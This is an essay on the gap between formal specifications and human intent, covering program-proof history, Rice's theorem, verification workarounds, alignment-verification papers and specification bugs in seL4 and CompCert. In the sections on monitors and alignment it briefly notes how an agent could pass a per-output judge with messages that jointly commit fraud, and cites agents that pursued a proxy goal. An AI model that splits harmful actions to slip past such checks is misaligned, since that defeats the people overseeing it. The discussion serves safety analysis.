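# The specification gap between formal verification and informal human values

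## What a proof of correctness establishes

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system satisfies a specification, given stated assumptions. A specification is a property written in a formal language, precise enough for a machine to check a proof about it. The practice grew out of work on program proofs in the 1960s, and engineers now apply it to processor designs, compilers, operating-system kernels and other systems where mistakes have serious consequences. A proof covers every input that the assumptions allow, whereas testing covers only the inputs tried.

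A person writes the specification, and it may differ from what the people concerned wanted. Their intent includes things they have never put into words. The specification gap is the difference between the written property and that intent. It exists even for a ten-line program, but it is much wider when the target is fairness, the avoidance of harm, or human values in general, for which nobody has a formal statement that others accept. Researchers who hope to prove things about AI systems face this wider gap.

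### The parts of a verification problem

To set up a verification problem, an engineer writes down three things:

- S, a model of the system
- E, a model of the environment in which the system will run
- Φ (the Greek letter phi), the property that the system should have

A program called a verifier then returns "yes" if S satisfies Φ in every situation that E allows, and "no" otherwise. A "no" usually comes with a counterexample, a run of the system that breaks the property. Some tools attach a proof to a "yes", so that a second program can check it. (No verifier can settle every program and every property, because the general problem is undecidable, so real tools sometimes give up or ask for help.)

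For a car that brakes by itself, S describes the controller, the mechanics of the car, the camera and the software that recognises objects. E describes the other cars and the pedestrians. Φ might require that the car, while moving, always keeps some minimum distance from everything else. Choosing E already involves a judgement. If E lets other drivers do anything physically possible, one of them can always ram the car, and the verifier returns "no" for every possible controller. If E contains only careful drivers, a "yes" is easy to get but doesn't apply to actual streets.

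The verifier works only with descriptions of the physical car, the street and the person who wanted a safe car.

### A sorting routine that meets its specification

Suppose somebody wants a routine that sorts whole numbers, and writes the specification as "the output is in ascending order". In symbols, if the output is the list b₁, …, bₘ, then bᵢ ≤ bᵢ₊₁ for every i from 1 to m − 1. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies this specification, because the list has no neighbouring pairs to compare. The proof takes one line and is valid. A program that always returns 1, 2, 3 also satisfies the specification.

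The missing clause is that the output must have the same elements as the input. If "the same elements" means only that the same values appear, a program can turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 and still satisfy the specification. The clause therefore has to require that each value appear as many times in the output as in the input.

For whole numbers, the two clauses fully determine the output, since a given collection of numbers has only one ascending arrangement. But they constrain only the list that the program returns. They don't require the program to finish, so one that runs forever satisfies them because it never returns a wrong answer. They also set no time limit. A program could try every possible ordering until it finds an ascending one, which for 20 different numbers means up to 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, or about 77 years at a billion per second. The clauses also allow the program to erase the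 original list or send a copy of it to a stranger. And if the user later wants to sort customer records by surname, the clauses don't determine which of two customers called Jones comes first.

An engineer can add a clause for each of these, and each new clause needs its own proof. W. D. Maurer, a computer scientist at George Washington University, described one such proof in a letter published in *Communications of the ACM* among the *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). His program sorts 100 numbers by moving along the list and comparing neighbours. It steps forward if they are in order; otherwise it swaps them and steps back, or forward if it is already at the start. Because the program moves in both directions, a fellow expert could not work out why it ever stops.

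Maurer found the answer about a mile down the interstate. Let I be the program's position and U the number of pairs, anywhere in the list, that are out of order, and consider the quantity 2U − I + 99. A step forward without a swap raises I by 1, so the quantity falls by 1. A swap followed by a step back lowers both U and I by 1, and the quantity again falls by 1. A swap at the start of the list lowers U by 1 and raises I by 1, for a fall of 3. The quantity is a whole number that never drops below zero while the program runs, so it cannot go on falling forever. (With 100 numbers it starts at 9,998 at most, which puts a ceiling on the number of steps as well.)

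A proof of correctness establishes that a program meets its specification, but it doesn't help anyone notice what the specification leaves out. In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith gives the example of a program that must take a number C and produce A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer proves it correct and enters 14, expecting 2 and 7, but gets 1 and 14. The programmer then amends the specification to exclude 1, and the next version returns −1 and −14.

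### Verification, validation and the trusted base

In engineering, verification establishes that the system model satisfies the specification, while validation checks that the specification expresses what people meant. A proof alone cannot complete validation. Maurer made the same distinction in his letter, between program correctness and specification correctness, and wrote of the second that "we have no way of proving what users want". His example of a bug that survives verification was a payment program that sends a check for $0.00 because nobody had specified that it shouldn't.

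Another correspondent, Richard Hill of A.C. Nielsen Management Services, thought the second kind of error was much more serious in practice. He cited a survey in which 69 data-processing organisations spent an average of 48 percent of their annual staff hours on maintenance and enhancement. Emergency fixes and routine debugging took only 17 percent of that time, while enhancements for users took 40 percent. These figures are suggestive, but they don't measure the specification gap, since some of the enhancements must have been new wishes rather than old ones that the specification had missed.

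The specification is part of what engineers call the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what it seems to mean. For the sorting routine, the base includes both clauses of its specification, the assumption that the inputs are whole numbers small enough for the machine to store, the verifier, the compiler that translates the program, and the processor that runs it. It also includes the documents from which people learned how the programming language behaves. Maurer offered to prove a two-page check-writing program correct for about $10,000, on the condition that he took no responsibility for errors in the language manuals, which had misled him before.

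Engineers can shrink parts of this base by verifying the compiler and then the processor. The builders of the C compiler CompCert and the operating-system kernel seL4 have already verified large pieces of software. Sometimes engineers can also take a specification out of the base by proving something about a bigger system that contains the specified component. If the component's specification is wrong in a way that matters, the proof about the bigger system fails. But the bigger system's specification then joins the base, and somebody has to judge whether it is right. Joshua Turner, of the insurer Penn Mutual Life, argued in another of the 1979 letters that a machine-readable specification is more or less another program, just as liable to error, so a verifier can only show that two encodings agree.

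### From intent to requirement to specification

In requirements engineering, the study of how to find out and write down what a system is for, Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson describe where this judgement comes in. Their paper "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997) separates the machine (the computer system to be built) from the environment (the part of the real world that the project concerns). Zave says of requirements that the environment "is not the most important thing--it is the only thing".

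A requirement, as Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, defines it, is a condition on the environment. A specification is a restricted kind of requirement: it gives a programmer enough to build the machine without knowing anything more about the environment. Domain knowledge connects the two, and consists of facts about the environment that hold whatever the machine does. If K is the domain knowledge, S the specification and R the requirement, then an engineer should be able to show that

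K, S ⊢ R

which means that R follows logically from K and S together. (S here stands for the specification, and no longer for the system model.) University teachers Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, call this the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula.

One of Smith's examples fits the formula well. Some traffic lights change when a metal detector under the road senses a car. Written out, the reasoning might go like this:

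- R: everyone who waits at the red light gets a green light within two minutes.
- K: everyone who waits at the red light sets off the detector.
- S: whenever the detector goes off, the controller turns the light green within two minutes.

R follows from K and S, and engineers could prove that the controller's program satisfies S. But a bicycle contains too little iron to set off the detector, so K is false, and a cyclist is left waiting at a red light even though every proof is still valid. Smith also saw a tractor stranded halfway across a junction when the cross traffic got its green light, because the designers had assumed that vehicles cross faster than tractors do.

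The formula helps locate the source of a failure. A verifier can check the program against S and the inference from K and S to R, but someone has to observe bicycles to check whether K is true. Whether R is what people want is a separate question. For example, perhaps nobody wants the guarantee to hold while an ambulance is coming down the other road.

A proof can't answer that last question. Each formula in a proof follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a proof can only relate formulas to other formulas. Somebody can translate R from ordinary language into a formula, but the intent itself can't be one. An engineer could write a formula meant to capture the intent and prove that R follows from it, but the same doubt applies to the new formula.

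In Zave and Jackson's vocabulary, the formal part stops at designations. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a glossary for students based on their paper, defines a designation as an informal description of what a basic formal term refers to. In the traffic example, "waits(x)" might designate "x has stopped behind the white line and wants to cross". Engineers can formally define further terms from designated ones, but all of these terms depend on the English descriptions, and a person has to decide whether a cyclist with one foot on the kerb counts as waiting.

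The logician J. Barkley Rosser asked anyone who offers a precise definition of a vague idea, "How do you intend to show that they are the same?" People can check the step from intent to requirement against examples and argue about the results, so it isn't arbitrary, but they also have to settle whose intent counts. Smith imagined a nation whose people want peace. The President takes that to mean a strong defence, the Defense Department takes it to mean nuclear weapons, and several offices later a technician is told to write a program that tells a two-volt signal from a four-volt one. Smith asked whether a correct program is one that does what the technician intended, what the people intended, or what everyone would say twenty years later should have been intended.

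### The argument over program proofs, 1979 to 1988

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) opens with Rosser's question, and it made this dispute public. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis mainly argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, restate it, use it and look for holes in it. Even so, a flaw in one published proof of the four-colour conjecture went unnoticed for eleven years. They argued that nobody would ever read the verification of a real program, because it is enormous and dull, so people could never come to believe it in the same way.

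They also objected on logical grounds that getting from an informal requirement to a formal program must involve an informal step at some point. They thought this self-evident and said they were dismayed that anyone disputed it. They also doubted that real specifications were ever complete, and cited the payroll of the French railways, which needed more than 3,000 pay rates, as an extreme case of complexity.

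Maurer gave the best answer. He granted the logical objection outright, and said that it applied to a view which he and most of his field had once held and had since abandoned. On his account a correctness argument has a formal step and an informal one, and needs both. As for unreadable proofs, nobody reads the machine code that a compiler produces either. People learn to trust the compiler. Leslie Lamport's letter in the same issue compared programmers who only test with geometers before Euclid, who could only try a theorem out on some diagrams. (In a later note on his *Letter to the Editor* (1979), Lamport complained that the paper had set sensible engineering against the most naive version of verification, though he conceded that the naive version had plenty of supporters.)

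De Millo and colleagues replied that there was no objective evidence that proofs found errors as well as ordinary testing did. It was fair to ask for such evidence in 1979. Their broader prediction, that nobody could verify a system big enough for real work, proved wrong because software now checks the proofs they thought no human would read. Their logical objection has held up much better, not least because their ablest critic accepted it.

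Smith argued that a program operates on a model of the world, and that every model leaves things out. Program verification concerns the relation between program and model, and contains no theory of how the model relates to the world. His example of a failure between model and world was the false alarm of 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack because its radar had picked up the rising moon. Even with a formal specification and a finished proof, the designers would have had no reason to think of the moon. Since a proof shows only that two formal descriptions are compatible, Smith wanted his colleagues to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency".

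More careful modelling helps less than one might hope, as Smith illustrated with a refrigerator. A buyer can specify its temperature, power, price and volume in a contract and still forget to require that it not throw objects when the door opens. A customer can also put a running toaster inside and complain that the refrigerator violates its temperature specification. Smith still thought proofs were useful, because trying to construct one forces people to write down their model, and they often find bugs in the process.

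In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), the logician Jon Barwise gave what is probably the best reply on behalf of verification. He argued that all applied mathematics has this gap. No theorem guarantees that a model fits the world, yet people calculate orbits and build bridges. Models of computers are better than most because people designed the computers, so the gap is real but usually small. But Barwise applied this reassurance only to the computer. Modeling the surroundings and the users, with their beliefs, wishes and skill with a mouse, is so much harder that he called the solar system "a piece of cake" by comparison. He therefore agreed with Smith on the part of the problem that Smith cared about most. Nancy Leveson, who writes on software safety, agrees too. In a much later column, quoted by the blogger egdaylight, she traces "virtually all accidents involving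 software" to unsafe requirements.

The philosopher James Fetzer went further than Smith in "Program Verification: The Very Idea" (1988), which drew a storm of angry letters. As Barwise reports the argument, a proof can give certainty about abstract objects such as algorithms. A program that runs on a computer is part of a physical system that causes things to happen, and people can know how physical systems behave only from experience, with the uncertainty that this brings. So a mathematical guarantee of a running program's performance is impossible in principle. Fetzer's target was a sentence by C. A. R. Hoare, a founder of the field, to the effect that programmers can deduce all the consequences of executing a program from its text. (A reader later pointed out that the quotation had lost Hoare's qualification "in any given environment".)

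Bevier, Smith and Young (a different Smith) answered that the difference between a physical logic gate and the Boolean function that describes it is too small to matter here. They argued that anyone who denies such a model can be useful denies that physical science is possible. They were willing to call verification a science of accurate prediction, which gives up the claim to certainty that Fetzer was attacking. John Dobson and Brian Randell, whom the journal's editor asked to referee, blamed both sides. They said verifiers had overstated what verification could do, and Fetzer had mistaken evidence that a program will work for an explanation of why it works. In their view, a proof shows that certain kinds of error are impossible. In *Program and Code*, Reiner Hähnle distinguishes the two things under dispute, calling the mathematical object a "program" and the artefact that runs on a device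 "code".

I think most verifiers would now grant that Fetzer's objection is correct, but it matters less than the controversy suggested because chips nearly always behave as modeled.

Barwise thought builders seldom asked the larger question of whether the program's algorithm is the one the real situation needs. If it isn't, he argued, it doesn't matter that the program computes it correctly.

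## Undecidability and the written property that every workaround needs

Barwise and Smith worried that builders would verify the wrong property. Some writers on AI safety start from a different obstacle, a theorem about what algorithms can decide. In *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, Rice (1953) proved that no general method can determine what arbitrary programs do. This applies to AI systems, since they are programs. Engineers have several ways around it, but all of them start from a property that somebody has already written down. Human values have no such written specification, and the lack of one is an earlier obstacle than undecidability.

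### Rice's theorem

A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on what a program computes, that is, on which output (if any) it gives for each input. "Returns its input list in sorted order" is semantic, and "has fewer than 100 lines" is not. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. According to Rice's theorem, every non-trivial semantic property is undecidable, which means that no algorithm gives the right yes or no for every program. (Rice stated the result for the sets of numbers that programs can list. The version for functions is now the usual one.)

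The proof starts from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program *a* ever stops on a given input *i*. Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can answer it in all cases. If one could, somebody could write a program that runs the algorithm on its own text and then does the opposite of the answer, so the answer would be wrong.

Now suppose that a verifier could decide, for every program, whether it always finishes and returns its input list correctly sorted. To find out whether *a* stops on *i*, write a new program T that takes a list and does two things:

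1. It runs *a* on *i* and ignores the result.
2. It sorts the list and returns it.

If *a* stops on *i*, then T is a correct sorting routine. If *a* runs forever, T never reaches step 2. The verdict on T would therefore settle whether *a* stops on *i*, for any *a* and *i*, and that is impossible. (Nobody has to run T, because the verifier works from its text.)

The argument doesn't depend on sorting. A program that never stops either has the property in question or lacks it. Since the property is non-trivial, some other program has the opposite status, and step 2 uses that program. For example, a program that runs forever satisfies the two sorting clauses of the previous section, so step 2 should return a wrong list. T then satisfies the clauses exactly when *a* runs forever.

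The theorem concerns a single method that must work for all programs. Rice added, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." Fox (2024) makes the same point about AI in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, stressing that the theorem leaves open whether somebody can prove something about a particular program. An engineer who has built one compiler, for example, needs a proof about only that compiler.

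### Five ways around the theorem

One option is to accept only programs in a restricted language. If every loop must fix its number of repetitions before it starts, then every program halts. Such programs compute the primitive recursive functions. Matos (2016) explains in *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions* that many other questions about these functions remain undecidable, including whether a function ever returns 0. For any program *a* and input *i*, let f(t) be 0 if *a* stops on *i* within t steps, and 1 otherwise. Computing f(t) takes at most t steps of simulation, so f always halts. But f returns 0 for some t exactly when *a* stops on *i*, so deciding whether f ever returns 0 would solve the halting problem.

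Some questions do become easy. An algorithm can check whether f(5) is 0 by computing f(5). The usual version of Rice's theorem, about functions, is therefore false for this class, and *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* (2015) describes exactly which properties an algorithm can decide. Rice's own version, about the sets of numbers that programs can list, still holds for this class. A language designer who cares about a property other than halting has to design the restriction for that property. For instance, a type checker can reject every program that could add a number to a name when run, along with some that never would. The designer chooses Φ when deciding what the rules should exclude.

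Abstract interpretation works on programs in ordinary languages but gives up exact answers. The tool replaces the program with a sound over-approximation, a model that allows every behaviour the program can show and possibly more. If no behaviour in the model violates Φ, the program satisfies Φ. Suppose a program reads a whole number x from 0 to 10, computes y = x² − x, and takes the square root of y + 10, while Φ forbids taking the square root of a negative number. A tool that tracks only ranges puts x² between 0 and 100 and y between −10 and 100, so y + 10 is never negative and the tool returns "yes" without trying any of the eleven inputs.

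If the program takes the square root of y itself, the same tool raises an alarm, because its range for y includes negative numbers. The alarm is false, since x² − x is never negative when x is a whole number, but the tool doesn't track that both occurrences of x have the same value. So the tool takes a program and Φ, and returns either "yes" or "don't know". Φ determines both which behaviours count as bad and which details the model must keep. For example, ranges are enough for checking square roots, but they don't show whether a list is in order.

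With proof-carrying code, the supplier of a program has to find the proof. The recipient publishes Φ, the supplier sends a program and a proof, and a small checker confirms that every step is valid and that the conclusion is Φ for that program. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. For example, Maurer's sorting program baffled a fellow expert, but anyone who has the quantity 2U − I + 99 can confirm that each step lowers it. The checker accepts or rejects, and it will reject a harmless program if the supplier couldn't find a proof. The recipient has to trust the checker and Φ, but the supplier can be a stranger or an AI system.

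Bounded checking covers every input up to some size, or every run up to some number of steps. The engineer supplies the program, Φ and the bound, and the tool returns a counterexample or reports that there is none within the bound. There are about 4.3 billion lists of four numbers from 0 to 255, so trying them all takes a few seconds at a billion per second. Lists of eight would take about 585 years, so practical tools analyze many inputs at once. Finding no counterexample among lists of four proves nothing about lists of five. The tool needs Φ to decide whether an output is right.

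A runtime monitor tests each output of an unverified controller before the output takes effect, rather than predicting what the controller will do. The test is derived from Φ. If an output fails, the monitor substitutes a simple fallback that engineers have already verified, so the outputs that take effect are acceptable.

The monitor has to test a stricter condition than Φ so that it can intervene in time. A car that travels at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If Φ requires it to stay 2 metres away from a stationary obstacle, the monitor must take over while at least 27 metres remain. Engineers have to work out this stricter condition from Φ and a model of the brakes. Also, a monitor can catch only violations that occur by some definite moment. It can detect that somebody has waited more than two minutes at a red light, but if the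 requirement were only that the light turn green eventually, no finite wait would violate it.

### The same methods without a written property

If Φ is instead "the program does nothing that people would object to if they understood it", a language designer can't tell which programs to exclude. An abstract interpreter has no defined set of bad states to check for, and the recipient of proof-carrying code has no formula to publish. A bounded checker can run the program on every short input but can't mark any output as wrong, and a monitor has no test to apply.

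Rice's theorem doesn't apply to such a phrase either. It applies to definite sets of functions, and a phrase that doesn't pick out a set is neither decidable nor undecidable. Fox makes a similar point about the word "intelligent". In 2021, Alfonseca and colleagues used Rice's theorem to argue that nobody can decide in general whether a machine is intelligent. Fox responds with the example of a version of ChatGPT that takes a year to reply to each question. Most people would probably hesitate to call it intelligent, however good the replies. If so, intelligence depends partly on how a program computes, and Rice's theorem doesn't settle whether it is decidable. It could still be undecidable, as some properties of this kind are. Fox concludes that the question stays open until somebody gives a more complete formal definition.

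Fox also separates three tasks: finding out what people want from intelligent machines, stating it precisely enough for a machine to interpret, and making sure machines comply. Undecidability matters only for the third. Fox calls the third task the "hard" problem and the first the "easy" one, though only by comparison, and suspects that Bertrand Russell would have thought the second impossible.

A person could act as the monitor and approve or block each output by judgement, without a written property. This can work, but proving anything about it still requires a specification. Engineers could prove that no output takes effect without approval, but that specification only concerns approvals, and a tired reviewer who approves everything would satisfy it. Engineers could also train a model to imitate the reviewer's verdicts, which would give them a Φ that a program can evaluate. That Φ would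 be a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what people care about, and any proof would be about the proxy.

### Building aligned systems from parts that halt

Melo, Máximo and two colleagues at Brazil's Instituto Tecnológico de Aeronáutica try to apply this theory to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Their paper, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), extends their preprint *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024). They assume that somebody has already supplied a judge, a program J that reads an input and an AI system's output and returns True if the output is acceptable. J must reject at least one output, and for every input it must accept at least one output. A system counts as aligned if J accepts its output on every input.

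Melo and colleagues' impossibility proof follows Turing's. Suppose a verifier could determine from any system's code whether the system is aligned in this sense. A system could then run the verifier on its own code. If the verdict is "aligned", the system gives an output that J rejects, and if the verdict is "misaligned", it gives only outputs that J accepts. The verdict is wrong either way. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that this restates Rice's theorem. They conclude that engineers should build systems from parts with proofs, instead of training an arbitrary system and trying to verify it afterwards.

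The construction starts with a finite set of components that have the desired property and a finite set of operations that preserve it. Any system assembled from these has the property too, and there are infinitely many such systems. This works for halting because one layer of a neural network takes a fixed amount of computation, and so does a finite stack of layers. Melo and colleagues don't give a comparable set of components for approval by J. They turn to bounded checking, which means checking 2ᴸ cases for a network with L bits of input, and to a filter that works like the runtime monitor. The filter runs J on each output and substitutes a stock acceptable output whenever J returns False.

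Their example is a network that rates its confidence that a picture shows a cat. A probability must lie between 0 and 1, so a final step forces the number into that range. This guarantee is real and easy to write down. The filter works for any J, good or bad, and they point out that the same procedure can make a system provably misaligned. They also say that the main practical difficulty is defining J.

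Guaranteed halting does not always make a system's other properties, including alignment, decidable, although the paper claims that it does. The function f described above always halts, but if J rejects the output 0 and accepts everything else, deciding whether f is aligned means deciding whether *a* halts on *i*. The claim does hold if inputs have a maximum length, as they do for the networks in the paper, because a tool can then check every input.

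Melo and colleagues care most about halting when a language model runs in a loop as an agent, choosing one action after another. They suggest a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They also want the space of possibilities to be tractable, around 2⁸⁰ states rather than the 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ that a megabit of memory allows. (At a billion per second, 2⁸⁰ checks would still take about 38 million years, so this assumes a great many machines.) They note that a J which checks one output of the model may not cover the whole loop. An agent could send twenty messages, each acceptable by itself, that together carry out a fraud, and to rule that out somebody has to write a different J that covers the whole sequence.

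### A trilemma about a target that doesn't exist

In the preprint *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, Agarwal (2026) uses A* for a function that would give every AI system an alignment score from 0 to 1. Agarwal holds that no formal A* exists and that more research won't supply one, because human values and intent resist complete formalisation. Agarwal asserts this without proving it, and the arguments for it need separate treatment. The makers of a medical device can measure its error as a distance from a defined target. But even if A* is only missing for now, someone who claims that an AI system is "99% aligned" has no target from which to measure the other 1 percent.

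Agarwal then supposes, for the sake of argument, that A* does exist, and argues that no verification procedure can combine three features:

- soundness: it never certifies a misaligned system
- generality: it certifies every aligned system, and the certificate covers all possible inputs
- tractability: its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size

Established results support the argument about running time. Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that checking a simple linear bound on the output of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long on some networks. Idealised versions of transformers, the networks behind current language models, can simulate any program, so Rice's theorem applies to them.

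The argument about internal structure is much weaker. Swapping two neurons in a network, along with their connections, changes the internals but leaves every output the same. Agarwal argues that two such networks may differ in alignment, so that a verifier that has to treat them alike gets one of them wrong. But the theorem's conditions also require A* to depend only on what a network computes, which means it can't give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. No A* can therefore satisfy all the conditions.

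The evidence for this step also concerns a different situation. In one experiment that Agarwal cites, researchers trained agents on game levels where a coin always lay at the far end, and the agents learned to head for the end instead of the coin. They behaved like coin-seeking agents on the training levels but not once the coin was moved, so the two kinds of agent never computed the same function.

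Agarwal also argues that a fast verifier can examine only finitely many inputs, and that two systems may agree on all of those and differ elsewhere. This is a sound objection to testing, but a verifier that works from the program's text doesn't have this limit. Maurer's argument, for example, covers every list of 100 numbers without trying one. The demand for generality is also severe, because it doesn't let a verifier answer "don't know". Agarwal grants that guarantees become possible again if a procedure may reject some aligned systems, and abstract interpretation and proof-carrying code already work this way. So the trilemma adds little to what was known about how hard it is to decide a defined property. The preprint's opening observation, that nobody has defined alignment, doesn't depend on the trilemma.

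### Systems designed for verification

Advocates of provably safe AI have a good answer to Rice's theorem, which is that nobody has to verify arbitrary programs. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, whose work Melo and colleagues present as complementary to their own, want engineers to build AI systems from components with proven safety properties. An engineer who develops a program and its proof together can rewrite any part that the tools fail to settle, and may never get stuck on an undecidable case.

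Some useful properties are also easy to write down, such as that a program never writes outside its own memory, or that a controller never drives two motors against each other. Engineers can state both in terms of the system's own actions. Specifying that a program does no damage elsewhere is much harder. A program might send a series of ordinary requests that set off an unknown fault in somebody else's database. To exclude this, Φ would have to describe the database, its faults, and every other system the program can reach, and designing the program for verification doesn't supply that description. Φ could instead forbid all outside contact, which is easy to write down but rules out most of what people want such a program to do.

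## Specification errors in seL4, CompCert and other verified systems

Engineers built the seL4 operating-system kernel, the CompCert C compiler and several server programs together with their proofs, and other people have spent years testing, using and attacking them. Some of the faults they found come from a property that left out something people wanted. Others come from an environment model that wrongly describes the hardware, the network or neighbouring code. A few come from tools that accepted programs they should have rejected. Wrong environment models account for most of the known bugs, but omissions from a property are much harder to notice.

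### The seL4 kernel

A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart, so a mistake in it can undermine everything that runs on top. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that leaves device drivers and most other services to ordinary programs. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, describe a version with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. They proved that the C code does only what a written specification allows, which is called functional correctness.

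Their proof links three descriptions of the kernel:

- the abstract specification (4,900 lines), which states what each request to the kernel does
- the executable specification (13,000 lines), which adds the data structures and algorithms
- the C code, translated into the logic of the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL

Each link is a refinement proof, which shows that for every step the more detailed description can take, the more abstract one allows a matching step. For example, the abstract specification lets the scheduler, which chooses the program that runs next, pick any program that is ready to run or an idle thread that does nothing. The executable specification narrows this to a fixed order of priorities. The abstract specification allows every such choice, so the refinement holds. But a scheduler that always chose the idle thread would also satisfy the abstract specification, even though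 no program would ever run.

Klein and colleagues write that a cynic might say the proof only shows that the C code has the same bugs as the specification. They agree that the proof "does not guarantee that the specification describes the behaviour the user expects". But they argue that people can check the abstract specification more easily than the C code, because it uses simpler concepts and is a third the size when both are in the same notation. The seL4 project also warns, in its current account of its proofs, that users may expect things of the kernel that the proofs don't cover. Its developers still test verified code, partly to confirm that the kernel's interface is what they intended.

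The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, including 9 spent on general tools and libraries. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2. Before work on the C proof began in earnest, student projects and a port to another type of processor had exposed 16 defects in the C code. The proof exposed another 144, many of them typos or misreadings of the specification. In 1979, De Millo and colleagues asked for evidence that proofs find errors as well as testing does. These results are some evidence of that, although a few student projects aren't a systematic test.

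The proof also exposed mistakes in the specifications. Linking the abstract specification to the executable one led to about 300 changes in the first and 200 in the second, and about half of them involved bugs in the algorithms or the design. A refinement proof can find such mistakes when the two specifications disagree, but it can't reveal something that both leave out.

Since 2009 the developers have extended the chain of proofs in both directions. On some processors, automatic tools now prove that the machine code does what the C code does, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted. At the other end of the chain, they have proved that the specification enforces integrity (no program changes data without authorisation), availability and confidentiality. Functional correctness also rules out several common kinds of error. seL4's *What the Proof Implies* lists buffer overflows (writing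 past the end of a block of memory), null-pointer errors, memory leaks and arithmetic overflows.

All of this depends on assumptions, which the developers list in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*:

- About 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors) and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct.
- The hardware works as its makers specify, and the kernel manages the processor's caches properly.
- Devices that can write directly to memory don't overwrite the kernel.
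- For confidentiality, the hardware model contains every channel through which information can leak.

The developers acknowledge that the last assumption is false. The confidentiality proof doesn't cover timing, for example, so one program might learn something about another by measuring how long an operation takes.

According to the seL4 project, nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code since 2009. In the same period, the developers found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code, and in the assumptions about hardware and compilers. The record for the verified code is impressive, but it covers only departures from the specification.

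*BP* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) gives an example of a false hardware model from seL4's confidentiality proof, which Toby Murray worked on. By their account, the proof was finished in November 2012 after 3.5 person-years of work. Murray and his colleagues warned at the time that information might still leak through parts of the processor that the kernel never reads. Within a month, Anna Lyons found such a leak. Certain ARM instructions set a small piece of internal state, and the kernel didn't clear it when switching between programs, so one program could conceivably set that state as a signal for the next to read. The hardware model didn't include this state because the kernel never used it, so the theorem was still valid.

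### CompCert and the Csmith tests

A faulty compiler can introduce errors into a correct program, so that a proof about the C code no longer holds for the code that runs. CompCert's developers proved that their compiler preserves the meaning of programs. The theorem, as stated in the CompCert manual, is that if the compiler produces code without reporting an error, that code's observable behaviour "improves on one of the allowed observable behaviors" of the source program.

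Observable behaviour here means the program's exchanges with the outside world, in order, plus whether and how the program ends. It excludes running time and memory use. A brake controller that sends the right command a minute late therefore has the same observable behaviour as one that sends it at once. The theorem refers to "one of" the allowed behaviours because C leaves some choices to the compiler, such as the order in which it evaluates the arguments of a function. "Improves" covers source programs that would run into an error, which the compiled version may avoid. And because the theorem applies only when the compiler reports no error, a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it. (CompCert accepts nearly all of C, but its users know that from trying it and not from the theorem.)

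To state the theorem, the builders needed a formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what every construct in a language does, for C and for the assembly language of each supported processor. They based the C semantics on the published standard and the assembly semantics on the manufacturers' manuals. Anyone who relies on the theorem has to trust these definitions. The compiler also passes through eight intermediate languages, each with its own semantics, but nobody has to trust those, because the final theorem mentions only C and assembly, and the proofs for the 15 stages in between must combine to prove it.

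About 10 percent of CompCert's algorithms are still unverified. According to the manual, the step that expands abbreviations in the source text before compilation has no mathematical specification, so there is no theorem to prove.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert and ten other compilers. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong, and a majority vote suggested which. Nobody needs to know the right output in advance, but each program must have only one correct meaning. The C standard lists 191 kinds of action whose effect is undefined and 52 for which a compiler may choose among several effects. Csmith therefore analyses each code fragment during generation, discards unsafe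 ones and adds run-time checks.

Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs, including 202 in the compiler LLVM and 79 in GCC. Every compiler they tested both crashed and silently produced wrong code when given valid programs.

CompCert's wrong-code bugs were all in its unverified front end, where they found six. In one of them, a function had to return the result of the comparison −1 ≤ (1 && x). The part in parentheses is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is true and the function should return 1, but the compiled version returned 0. Two further bugs came from the semantics of the PowerPC processor. CompCert produced an instruction to reserve 44,432 bytes of memory, although the instruction has only 16 bits for that number and can't go beyond 32,768. The formal semantics had no such limit, so the instruction worked in the model. In practice the assembler, the program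 that turns assembly language into machine code, rejected it. (Yang and colleagues also made CompCert crash a handful of times.)

Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimisation stages, although all the other compilers they tested had bugs in theirs. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover more of the front end, and about six processor-years of further testing found no case in which CompCert produced wrong code. These results are also some evidence that CompCert's formal semantics of C is correct, because the tests compared CompCert with other compilers and not with its own semantics, so a misreading of the standard could have shown up as a difference. The tests could only reveal misreadings of features that appeared in Csmith's programs, which at the time did not include strings or floating-point numbers.

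### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three verified research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Distributed systems like these keep copies of the same data on several servers, so that the service survives when one crashes. The researchers read the code and specifications, looking for bugs known from other systems, and ran the servers while a tool duplicated and reordered network packets and caused disk errors. They found 16 bugs: two in specifications, three in verification tools, and 11 in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network.

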